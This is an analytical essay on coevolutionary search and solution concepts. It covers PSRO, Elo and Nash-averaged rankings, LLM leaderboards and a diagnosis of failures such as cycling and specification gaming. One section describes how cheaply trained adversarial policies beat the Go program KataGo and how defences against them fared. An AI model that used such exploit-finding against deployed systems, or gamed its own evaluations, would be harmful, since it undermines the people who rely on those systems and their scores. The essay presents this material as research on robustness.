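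Testing against random opponents is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. If a champion beats 300 randomly drawn opponents in a row, the designer can be about 95 per cent confident that it loses to fewer than 1 per cent of opponents of that kind. That may be enough if the goal is a good expected outcome, but it isn't enough for a guarantee, because an adversary would look for the few opponents that beat the champion.

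The designer can test the returned answer by freezing it and running a new search for a best response, the opponent that does the most damage to it. Because the answer no longer changes, this is an ordinary optimisation problem with a fixed scoring function. If the valve program returns A and C with equal probability, the new search would find that t1 leaves an average of 5 buildings supplied and t3 leaves 4.5. The mixture therefore guarantees an average of 4.5, slightly below the equilibrium value of 4.74. The opponent must not know which placement the program has drawn, or the check will measure a different goal.

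Finding an opponent that brings a solution's score below its claimed guarantee disproves the guarantee. Failing to find one is weaker evidence because the search may have been poor, so the search is worth repeating with different starting points and methods. To test a Nash equilibrium, the designer has to search on each side for a change of strategy that would benefit that side while the other side's strategy stays fixed. To test a Pareto set, the designer should search for new candidates that dominate a member of the set and for trade-offs that the set has missed.

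Teams need a broader search than replacing one member at a time. In the climbing game, the team Y–Y, which scores 7, would pass a check of that kind, and only a search that changes both members together can find X–X, which scores 11.

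## Applying the same choice to self-play and model rankings

Neural networks can also learn by playing each other, which is called self-play when a network's opponents are copies of itself. The networks improve through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, rather than through mutation and selection. But the designer still has to decide how much each opponent counts, and so does anyone who ranks finished systems by their results.

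### Response oracles and the rule for mixing opponents

Networks that learn together can become good only at playing each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training pairs of agents in separate runs and then swapping partners. In a game of laser tag on a small map, two agents from the same run scored an average of 30.44 points between them, while two from different runs scored 20.03, or 34 per cent less. On the largest of three maps, the loss was 72 per cent. In a game where agents only collected apples, swapping made almost no difference.

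Their remedy, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing pool of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute a mixture, meaning a probability for each stored policy, for every player.
2. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
3. Add the new policies to the pool and play the missing match-ups, so that the table of results is complete.

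The designer can use any rule to compute the mixture, and that choice determines the solution concept. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the pool holds Rock and Paper, and Paper was added more recently.

| Rule for the mixture | Mixture | Best reply | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy only | Paper | Scissors | Rock follows, and the cycle repeats |
| Equal weight on every policy trained so far | Half Rock, half Paper | Paper | The record slowly approaches one third each |
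| Nash equilibrium of the pool | Paper | Scissors | The next mixture is one third each, and no reply beats it |

The second rule is fictitious play. The third is the double oracle method, which closely resembles Ficici and Pollack's Nash memory of 2003. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) still cites Nash memory.

Lanctot and colleagues modified the equilibrium rule by giving every stored policy a minimum probability, because a policy that trains only against equilibrium opponents may never see the situations that weaker or stranger opponents create. This moves the goal some way from equilibrium towards a good average result against the whole pool.

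Their results in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, show the effect of such a compromise. They measured distance from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching alone to its best reply. A neural version of fictitious play eventually came closer to equilibrium than PSRO, but PSRO won more against a fixed set of opponents. The better method therefore depends on whether the designer wants a guarantee or a high average against those opponents.

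The output rule also matters here. A variant of PSRO that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel uses fewer computing resources, and it reduced the laser-tag losses considerably. The table compares returning the variant's full mixture of policies with returning only its last policy.

| Map | Agents that simply learn together | Full mixture | Last policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 34% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
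| Medium | 63% | 8.2% | 27% |
| Large | 72% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

The mixture lost less on two maps and slightly more on the third, so returning it was usually, but not always, the safer choice.

### Go programs that win almost every game but one kind

KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. There were two reasons to expect it to be hard to exploit as well. Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and earlier research had argued that games like Go contain fewer rock-paper-scissors loops as the players get better.

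*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by freezing KataGo and training a new opponent to beat it. Training the opponent took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows how often the opponent won as KataGo searched more deeply before each move.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
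| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The opponent beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form an intransitive loop that includes a superhuman player. If players draw their colours at random, an equilibrium strategy limits every opponent to an average win rate of 50 per cent. KataGo with 4,096 steps therefore falls short of equilibrium by at least 47 percentage points.

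KataGo's high win rate against earlier versions, other programs and people was evidence that it had met a different goal, a good expected outcome against those opponents. The convergence results concern methods such as fictitious play, whereas training against the current network more closely resembles the "latest policy only" rule, which has no such guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that some weaknesses were inevitable, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. The surprise was how little computation a search needed to find one that years of self-play and public use had missed.

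The same gap appears in a card game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents of nearly equal strength in direct play were 28 points apart against an opponent trained specifically to beat them. Each agent faced only one such training run, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions that occur during the attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 search steps. But after further training, the opponent won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network when it used 4,096 steps.

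Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training an attacker after each defence was in place.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
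| A different type of neural network, the transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is a small coevolutionary algorithm, and it made what Miconi calls historical progress. With a moderate amount of search, each new defender usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds. But a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders won 81 per cent of games against the final defender at 512 search steps, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 steps, so the defence did make the program harder to exploit.

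Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program fully. Their collection grew slowly because training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest that PSRO or other methods that maintain a population might be more robust, but neither team tested this on Go.

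The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and the more recent evidence is less systematic. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that the best programs still have a weakness that lets people beat them, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. He gave no win rates, but his remark fits an earlier result in which one of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won when giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

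观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game through cautious, conventional play. The match is evidence about the gap in ordinary strength between him and KataGo, not about whether KataGo is still exploitable.

### Programs that language models evolve

Some recent coevolutionary systems use a language model to write and modify the competitors. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses language models to generate policies that people can read. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolve programs for the game Core War. These programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and edits existing ones, and the simulator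 scores them.

In a battle between N warriors, the game awards N points, spread evenly over time, to the warriors still running. In a duel, a warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through and survives to the end gets 1.5 points, and the opponent gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues use this score in two designs that optimise different things.

| Design | What the search optimises | What the researchers measure afterwards |
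|---|---|---|
| Single round | Expected score against one human-written warrior | Share of human-written warriors beaten or tied, by one evolved warrior and by the whole set |
| Many rounds | Expected score in a battle with all earlier champions | Share of 317 human-written warriors that one champion beats or ties in duels |

In the single-round design, they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. For 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie, but an individual evolved warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average. Both figures come from the same search, but the first treats the whole set of evolved warriors as the solution, which is relevant to someone who can inspect the opponent before choosing from the set. Someone who must enter a single program needs the second figure, which measures how well one warrior does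 on its own.

The many-round design starts from one human-written warrior and adds a champion in each round. Across 96 runs, the champions beat or tied a growing share of the human-written warriors. This is a fairly demanding test of generality, because the search rewarded something else. A warrior can do well in a group battle by surviving while its rivals crash each other, but that doesn't help it in a duel. The human-written warriors may also play quite differently from the champions' ancestors. One champion, which Kumar and colleagues selected as an example of strong performance, beat or tied 84.5 per cent of the human-written warriors.

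They also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face. Facing ten instead of one reduced the number of three-way loops by 77 per cent. But the champions became more general even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. Every round still began its search from all the earlier champions, including those that no longer served as opponents, so this result doesn't show that memory is unnecessary.

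Both measurements are averages over a fixed set of human-written programs, so they don't measure how exploitable a champion is. The researchers could test that directly with the single-round design by freezing the final champion and evolving a warrior against it.

### Rankings as solution concepts

A ranking also needs a rule for which opponents or tasks count. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

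1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning. The ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. Elo is therefore a kind of average, so copies of a player or task can distort it.

Elo gives each player a single number, so it also cannot represent loops. Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example with two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70 per cent of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo wrongly predicted that the first version would lose to the second and beat Zen.

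They also applied Nash averaging, whose ratings don't change when copies are added, to 54 Atari video games. They imagined one player choosing among 20 agents and another choosing the hardest games. The human baseline tied for first place, which they took as a sign that the usual average overstated the programs' lead by including many games that suit programs. The tie is weak evidence of equal ability, since all agents in an equilibrium mixture get the same rating by definition, but it does show that the programs had not made the human redundant. The result may also depend on how they put the games on a common scale.

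### Ratings that steer the development of language models

Developers try to raise their models' rankings, so the rating rule can become the goal of a much larger search. On the website Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and compare language models' answers, and the site turns these comparisons into Elo scores. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers pursue such scores.

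In their simulation, a model is a list of skill levels and a prompt is a set of weights on those skills. A model's advantage over a rival is the weighted sum of their differences in skill. If the average weights are 0.5 for coding, 0.3 for mathematics and 0.2 for writing, one extra unit of coding skill raises a model's average advantage by 0.5, while one extra unit of writing skill raises it by only 0.2. A developer who wants a higher rating will therefore work on coding.

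The simulation repeatedly added a new model that would rank first. Across 32 trials with Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialised in whichever skills the initial prompts happened to favour. They specialised even more when the prompts also evolved. Each new prompt was the one out of 64 that best separated the existing models, much like the reward for informative tests in coevolution. Since the models differed most in the favoured skills, the prompts concentrated on those skills too. When equilibrium ratings guided the choice of both models and prompts, both remained varied. The simulation shows how a rating rule could narrow development, but it does not measure how much this has happened to real models, whose developers have other goals and whose skills overlap.

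For real models, Liu and colleagues define a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model. The king scores when a judge prefers its model's answer, the rebel usually scores when the king loses, and the prompt player scores when the answers differ in quality. A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to it from the equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the rating is zero for the models the king uses and zero or less for all others.

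This game can have many equilibria. The usual method chooses the one with the most even spread of probability, but this brings back the problem of copies. If the options are A and ten copies of B, an even spread gives B a total of 10/11 instead of one half. Liu and colleagues devised a measure of evenness that treats identical options as one. On a real set of model comparisons, they report that the resulting ratings were unaffected by redundant data and agreed with intuition. They warn against reading the ratings as an objective ranking, because the judge was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and may have favoured answers like its own.

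The ratings are protected against copies, but they still depend on the designers' choices. The designers reward prompts for separating models, so the prompt player gets no reward for a common task that every model does equally well. They also made the rebel lose whenever it picks the same model as the king. A company choosing a model for its staff might still prefer to rank models by their average score on the questions its staff ask.

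## Telling a wrong goal from weak search and from gaming

When a coevolutionary program returns a bad answer, there are four places to look for the cause:

- Wrong target: the rules for evaluation, selection and output pursue a different concept from the one the designer intended.
- Unsteady target: the program pursues the intended concept, but that concept is not monotonic, so a new discovery can make the answer worse.
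- Poor search: the concept is right, but the program has run too few interactions to estimate the scores well, or has never generated a good candidate.
- Faulty scoring: the interaction function itself gives credit for something the designer doesn't want.

The four valve placements can illustrate all of them. Under t1, t2 and t3, A supplies 10, 10 and 0 buildings, B supplies 4, 4 and 4, C supplies 0, 2 and 9, and D supplies 3, 4 and 4. Suppose the water company wants to supply the most buildings on average over three equally likely kinds of damage.

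| Cause | What happened | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The damage evolved until 80 per cent of it was t3 | C | A |
| Unsteady target | The search discovered t2, then t3, and stopped | C | A |
| Poor search | Each placement had one random trial, and A met t3 | B, C or D | A |
| Faulty scoring | A bug gave A a score of 10 on t1 instead of 0 | A | B |

In the first case, with t1 and t2 at 10 per cent each, C averages 7.4 against the current damage, compared with 4 for B, 3.9 for D and 2 for A. The scores are all correct, so the only error is in the weights. Running more trials would make the program select C more reliably.

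In the second case, the program gives equal weight to every kind of damage it has found, as the company wants. It reports A when it has found only t2. Once it finds t3, C averages 5.5 and A averages 5, so the program switches to C. If it then found t1, it would switch back to A. In the third case, A is tested on t3 in one run out of three, scores 0 and loses. Testing every placement on all three kinds of damage would remove the error.

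In the fourth case, unlike the others, the table is wrong. A's true average is 3.33, lower than B's 4 and the 3.67 of C and D, but its recorded average is still 6.67. A search that generates many placements will tend to find such bugs, since any placement that triggers one scores well and leaves offspring.

Changing the solution concept may hide the bug. Under maximin, the program would return B, the right answer, because A still has a recorded 0 on t3. But a second bug that gave A a 5 on t3 would put A back in first place. Switching to Nash equilibrium would be worse. The program would recommend the same mixture of A and C as before, with a recorded guarantee of 4.74 buildings, but the true guarantee would be 0 because neither placement supplies any building under t1.

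### A test for each cause

Checking the scoring first makes sense because the other tests rely on the scores being correct. The designer can recheck the returned candidate's best results with a second simulator, a hand calculation or a physical trial. These results are the most important to check because selection favours errors that raise a score. For placement A, recalculating the water flow under t1 would be enough.

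To test for a wrong goal, the designer can apply the program's own rules to a small problem with a complete table of outcomes. This removes sampling error, so if the rules still pick the wrong candidate, the rules are at fault. On larger problems, the designer can add a known good candidate to a late population and check whether selection keeps it. In the climbing game, an added X scores badly when almost every partner plays Z, so selection removes it even though the best team needs X. If an added candidate scores well but is lost through mutation, that suggests a problem with the search.

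To check for an unsteady target, the designer can replay the run's records and apply the output rule to the data the program had after each discovery. If the answer gets worse at a stage where the program had lost no data and had tested every known candidate on every known test, forgetting and sampling error cannot be the cause. If the answer becomes right once all the tests are known, the solution concept itself was suitable. Jung and Rowe's *Convergence of preference functions* studies when choices based on partial information converge to the choice that full information would give. Such convergence gives the designer a reason to wait out setbacks, which is missing when the target is wrong.

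Researchers can test for poor search by keeping the scores and rules the same while running more trials or replacing the search method. Service proposed a generalisation of coevolution in which other techniques, such as simulated annealing, can replace evolution. Simulated annealing accepts some steps to worse solutions early on and fewer later. If a different method finds a better answer by the same standard, the original search was inadequate.

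If no method does better, there may be nothing better to find. *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) suggests that cycling and loss of gradient come as much from the benchmark as from the algorithm, because the predator-and-prey set-ups of earlier research may leave no room for more sophisticated strategies. This can't be true of all such set-ups, since Simione and Nolfi's robots kept improving for around 100,000 generations. But the possibility is a reason to establish that a better answer exists before blaming the program for missing it.

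An experiment with language models shows how to test for a wrong target. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) evolves written constitutions for two factions, Blue and Red. In a diagnostic run, Blue's constitution stayed fixed while Red's evolved for 30 generations, selected only on Red's own score. In a zero-sum contest, one faction's score would fall by as much as the other's rose. Instead, the correlation between the two scores was +0.088, and their sum varied between 1.09 and 1.31. Red learned to gather resources for its own projects, and its score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by generation 7 and then levelled off.

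The scoring formula explains why, since Red's score depended only on Red's own results and harming Blue earned nothing in itself. When the researchers selected instead for Red's score minus Blue's, the dynamics changed qualitatively. The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because the run used only two random seeds and Blue's score barely moved. The formula is better evidence, because anyone could have predicted from it before the run that selection would not directly reward Red for attacking.

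### Cycling has several causes

The evidence for a wrong target is sometimes strong. In Hawk–Dove, keeping the fitter half of the population produces endless cycles, while proportional selection with the same payoffs reaches the equilibrium. Since only the selection rule differs, it must cause the cycles.

Rock-paper-scissors is a less clear case. Proportional selection has the right resting point, the equal mixture, but the population circles around it. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* compares intransitive systems of this kind to Hamiltonian systems in physics, such as a frictionless pendulum, which keeps swinging because it loses no energy. If the designer wants the mixture, the target is right but the search fails to settle on it. If the program returns its current champion, its output rule is also wrong, and would still be wrong if the search settled. The same paper notes that intransitivity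 can help by keeping a population diverse, so removing every intransitive loop is not necessarily an improvement.

Funes and Pujals analysed the effect of intransitivity on an algorithm that keeps one individual, mutates it at random, and replaces it whenever the mutant wins. Each individual is a pair of numbers, and the mutants that beat it lie in certain directions from it. In the games they studied, these directions are the same for every individual, so the average winning step determines where the process goes in the long run.

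| Average winning step | Long-run behaviour | Effect of choosing the best of many mutants |
|---|---|---|
| A step that beats the current individual | Steady progress | Progress continues |
| A step that loses to the current individual | Later individuals lose more and more reliably to early ones | The decline stops |
| Zero | Random drift | The drift continues |

The intransitive numbers game, which compares individuals on the number where they are closest, belongs in the first row. If mutations can go up to 1 unit in any direction, half of all mutants beat their parent. Half of these winners are higher on both numbers, and the other half are bad trades, with a small gain on one number and a larger loss on the other. The average winner is still about 0.12 higher than its parent on each number. In the earlier sequence, where the population got worse with every win, every winner was a bad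 trade. The chance that four winners in a row are bad trades is 1 in 16, and for twenty it is about one in a million.

The second row points to poor estimation, because comparing more mutants with one another corrects the error without changing the rules of the contest. Funes and Pujals fully proved their results for larger populations only for games with three sectors of winning and losing directions, so this remedy may be less general than the result for a single individual.

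In the third row, neither a larger population nor a memory of recent champions helps, because the winning directions balance exactly and no direction makes an individual better overall. The problem has no single best individual, so the remedy for a designer who wants one is to ask for a different form of answer, such as a mixture. Funes and Pujals point out that an exact balance is infinitely unlikely in a game chosen at random. Designers do choose balanced games on purpose, though, such as rock-paper-scissors.

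Funes and Pujals also found a failure that can occur even when the goal is correct. Suppose neither number can exceed 100. The individual (100, 100) beats everyone else, but the algorithm approaches it without ever settling there. At (99.9, 99.9), most mutants that are higher on both numbers would exceed the limit. Of the mutants that stay within the limit and still win, only about 5 per cent improve both numbers. The others gain at most 0.1 on one number and lose an average of about 0.5 on the other. Funes and Pujals suggest making mutations smaller near the edge, which changes the search but not the goal.

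Before choosing among these causes, the designer has to establish that the population is cycling. *PopuLoRA* (2026) coevolves teacher language models, which set problems, with student models, which solve them. It describes an oscillating arms race in which the teachers' problems are at times too hard for the students, who then catch up. The lead could alternate like this while both sides improve or while both return to earlier behaviour, because the ratings compare them only with each other. Testing current students on much earlier problems would help to distinguish the two cases. The CIAO plot makes a similar comparison by showing how current individuals fare against their opponents' ancestors, but it can mislead. Cartlidge found previously undocumented ambiguities in it and concluded that it should be used alongside other charts.

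### Forgetting is usually a failure of memory

The evidence mostly suggests that forgetting comes from poor search, which here includes failing to keep what the search has found. In the Nash memory, the cycle returns if Rock is discarded but not if it is kept in reserve, even though the solution concept is the same. In de Jong's experiments, the same generator got worse without an archive and improved with one. *Overcoming Binary Adversarial Optimisation with Competitive Coevolution* (2024) cites an algorithm, RLS-PD, that has a forgetting problem when searching for a Nash equilibrium, so an algorithm can aim for an equilibrium and still lose it.

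A population may also lose an ability because the solution concept does not require it. If a company wants the best average, a placement that copes better with common leaks should replace one that copes with a rare earthquake. Under maximin or Pareto comparison, the same loss could be a serious error. To check whether it was, the designer can restore the lost individual and score it by the intended concept on all known tests. If it belongs in the answer, the program should have kept it.

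### Overspecialisation without any loops

In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack (2003) found that focusing, or overspecialisation, in transitive games can be more troublesome for coevolutionary algorithms than intransitivity. They first proved that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles the numbers game, because individuals can be placed in a space with several dimensions and each contest treated as a comparison of their coordinates. They then reached their finding about focusing by testing a simple algorithm designed to counter it.

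The proof makes the experiments relevant to more problems than the numbers game, but it doesn't show how often focusing is the greater danger, which depends on how many dimensions a problem has and how mutation affects them. The finding shows that a designer who sees specialists in a population shouldn't assume that a loop produced them.

The two causes are harder to separate in Watson and Pollack's demonstration of overspecialisation. Each player in their game is a list of ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number at the position where the two lists differ most. This rule allows loops with as few as three numbers: (7, 6, 4) beats (4, 8, 4), and (7, 4, 7) beats (7, 6, 4), but (4, 8, 4) beats (7, 4, 7). With only two numbers, the rule amounts to comparing totals, so no loop is possible.

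Funes and Pujals seem to disagree with Bucci and Pollack, since they count Bucci's focusing game as well behaved. In their description of it, a newcomer wins if it is higher on either of two numbers. Their result depends heavily on the assumption that mutations in every direction are equally likely. In a simple case where mutation changes each number independently and is equally likely to raise or lower it, the newcomer wins unless both numbers fall.

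| Size of a rise | Size of a fall | Changes that win | Average change in each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) | +1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | (+1, +1), (+1, −3), (−3, +1) | −1/3 |

When rises and falls are equal, the good and bad trades cancel out and the population improves. When falls are larger, the population gets worse, even though the contest and selection rule are the same. Harmful mutations are common in practice, so a proof that assumes balanced mutation gives only limited assurance of progress. Pareto comparison would avoid the decline in both rows because it accepts only newcomers that are higher on both numbers.

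This suggests that overspecialisation often results from a wrong target during the run, even if a perfect individual would still rank first. The program accepts trade-offs that the designer would reject. Jaśkowski and Krawiec write that combining many outcomes into a single score is one of the reasons for overspecialisation, cycling and disengagement.

In his doctoral thesis, Jaśkowski tested a selection method without such scores. It draws a group of individuals at random, runs a knockout tournament among them, and selects the winner. He proved that if the payoffs are transitive, the population behaves exactly as in a traditional evolutionary algorithm. In his experiments, the method did as well as or better than single-population coevolution with scores, and it produced BrilliAnt, which won the Ant Wars contest. So a combined score is at least unnecessary on the problems he studied. Where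 the two methods did equally well, though, the results give no reason to think the score did harm.

Small samples can also produce specialists. If a specialist beats the 15 opponents it happens to meet but scores lower than a generalist on a full set with the intended weights, the designer needs more or better-chosen tests. If the program's rule would select the specialist even with the full set, the designer has to change the rule.

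### Disengagement and the limits of the theory

Disengagement is the hardest failure to blame on a wrong solution concept. If every sorting network fails every list in the current population, all the networks have the same average and worst scores, and none dominates another. Switching between these three concepts would still give selection no basis for choosing between networks. The intended concept may be right, but the program needs different tests to apply it. Until it has them, the population drifts, as Cartlidge explains.

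The first numbers game fits this diagnosis, because giving each individual 15 opponents instead of one prevented disengagement without changing the contest or the goal.

One could reply that the tests had a wrong goal of their own, since the program rewards them for winning while the designer wants them to be informative. This is a fair extension of Ficici's idea, and it is supported by Cartlidge's success in reducing disengagement by rewarding parasites less for total victory. But rewarding tests for spreading out the candidates' scores doesn't always work. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) reports that Ashlock and colleagues tried this without success, because individuals that allowed their opponents widely varying scores typically posed little challenge, and a useful test must be hard enough as well as informative.

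Disengagement may also come from the problem itself. O'Reilly and colleagues note that failures can arise from a competitive imbalance, particularly when the two sides have different sets of possible behaviours. If attackers can choose from thousands of methods and defenders from only ten, one side may pull ahead under any reasonable scoring rule. Disengagement can also be temporary. The students in *PopuLoRA* recovered after periods when the problems were too hard for them, presumably because some problems still separated better students from worse ones.

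### Relative overgeneralisation fits the theory best

Of the five failures, relative overgeneralisation most clearly supports Ficici's claim. It occurs even in Wiegand's idealised model, which rules out sampling error and lost individuals. Changing how the program combines a part's results can also fix it.

Even with the right rule, poor search can contribute to failure if the program tries too few partners. If the designer wants dependable parts, averaging may be the right rule, in which case the result isn't a failure.

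### Can the theory explain too much?

A sceptic might object that any behaviour fits some solution concept if the concept is chosen afterwards. When the valve program returns C, one person can say that it was maximising the average with 80 per cent t3, and another that it was maximising the score on t3 alone. A third can define a solution as whatever the program returns, but that definition fits every possible run and so explains nothing.

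The answer is to derive the concept from the program's rules before looking at the results, and then make a prediction that could fail, because an explanation made up afterwards cannot fail. For Hawk–Dove, the rule of keeping the fitter half predicts the exact Hawk share in every generation. Wiegand's two-peak experiment tested a prediction of this kind. His populations were finite and had mutation, which his model left out, so they could have avoided the lower peak.

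A good prediction also covers what will happen if the designer changes one rule. In the valve example, someone who blames the drifting damage should expect the program to return A once each kind of damage has a fixed weight of one third. If it still returns C, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

This answer works best for simple models. For neural networks or language models, a designer can see what the scoring formula rewards but can rarely calculate where training will end. Some programs may not have a recognisable target, such as those whose selection rules led to chaos in the study by Ficici and colleagues. Saying that such a program implements "the wrong concept" means little more than that it doesn't implement the right one, though the description correctly implies that more computing time won't produce the equilibrium.

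Cartlidge attributes all of these failures to relative fitness, meaning scores that depend on the other individuals present. This is true, but successful coevolutionary programs also use relative fitness, so it can't explain why one run fails and another succeeds. Miconi's distinction between three kinds of progress concerns how researchers judge a run. It is compatible with Ficici's claim because choosing a solution concept includes deciding which opponents count.

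Little of the evidence about the five classic failures involves faulty scoring. In Hawk–Dove and the climbing game, the payoffs are correct by definition, yet the failures still occur. The numbers games are more ambiguous. The program scores every contest correctly if the designer wants an individual that wins contests. But if the designer wants high numbers, one could call the scoring faulty, because a contest based on only one number rewards something slightly different. So whether a failure comes from a wrong target or faulty scoring depends partly on what the designer says a single interaction should measure.

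### Two meanings of gaming

Whether specification gaming includes target mismatch depends on what counts as the literal objective.

On a narrow reading, the specification is the interaction function, which defines what counts as a good result in one encounter. Placement A then games the specification, because its score of 10 under t1 corresponds to no water, but placement C doesn't, because it supplies 9 buildings under t3. This reading reserves "gaming" for false scores and helps the designer choose the right repair, which is to fix the simulator for A and the weights for C. It also implies that KataGo's defeats by a weak specialist don't show that KataGo gamed its training, since its self-play wins were genuine under the rules of Go.

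On a broad reading, the specification includes every rule that determines what the program rewards and returns. C satisfies those rules perfectly but leaves the company with the wrong valves, so it fits the definition. The case for this reading is that the designer wrote both the averaging rule and the simulator, and the company gets the wrong valves whichever one is flawed. The boundary between the two can also be arbitrary. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, one could treat Red's score as the outcome of the interaction, or treat both factions' scores as the outcome and locate the flaw in the selection rule, which uses only one of them.

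Cartlidge's chess players, who lose on purpose as Black, are a hard case for the narrow reading of gaming. Each result is correct under the rules of chess, and testing the players against independent opponents would expose them without changing how games are scored. By the tests above, this is a wrong target, because the program gives too much weight to opponents who cooperate. Yet losing on purpose looks more like gaming than the valve placements do. A defender of the narrow reading could say that the interaction function was meant to score games in which both sides try to win, so a thrown game gets a false score.

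The broad reading has the opposite problem, because it includes cases that don't resemble exploitation. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that returns its latest champion satisfies its own output rule but doesn't give the designer the mixture they wanted, even though no loophole was exploited. Calling this gaming might lead the designer to search the strategies for an exploit when the error is in the line of code that chooses the output.

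Poor search isn't gaming under either reading. A program that misses A because it ran too few trials hasn't satisfied even its literal objective.
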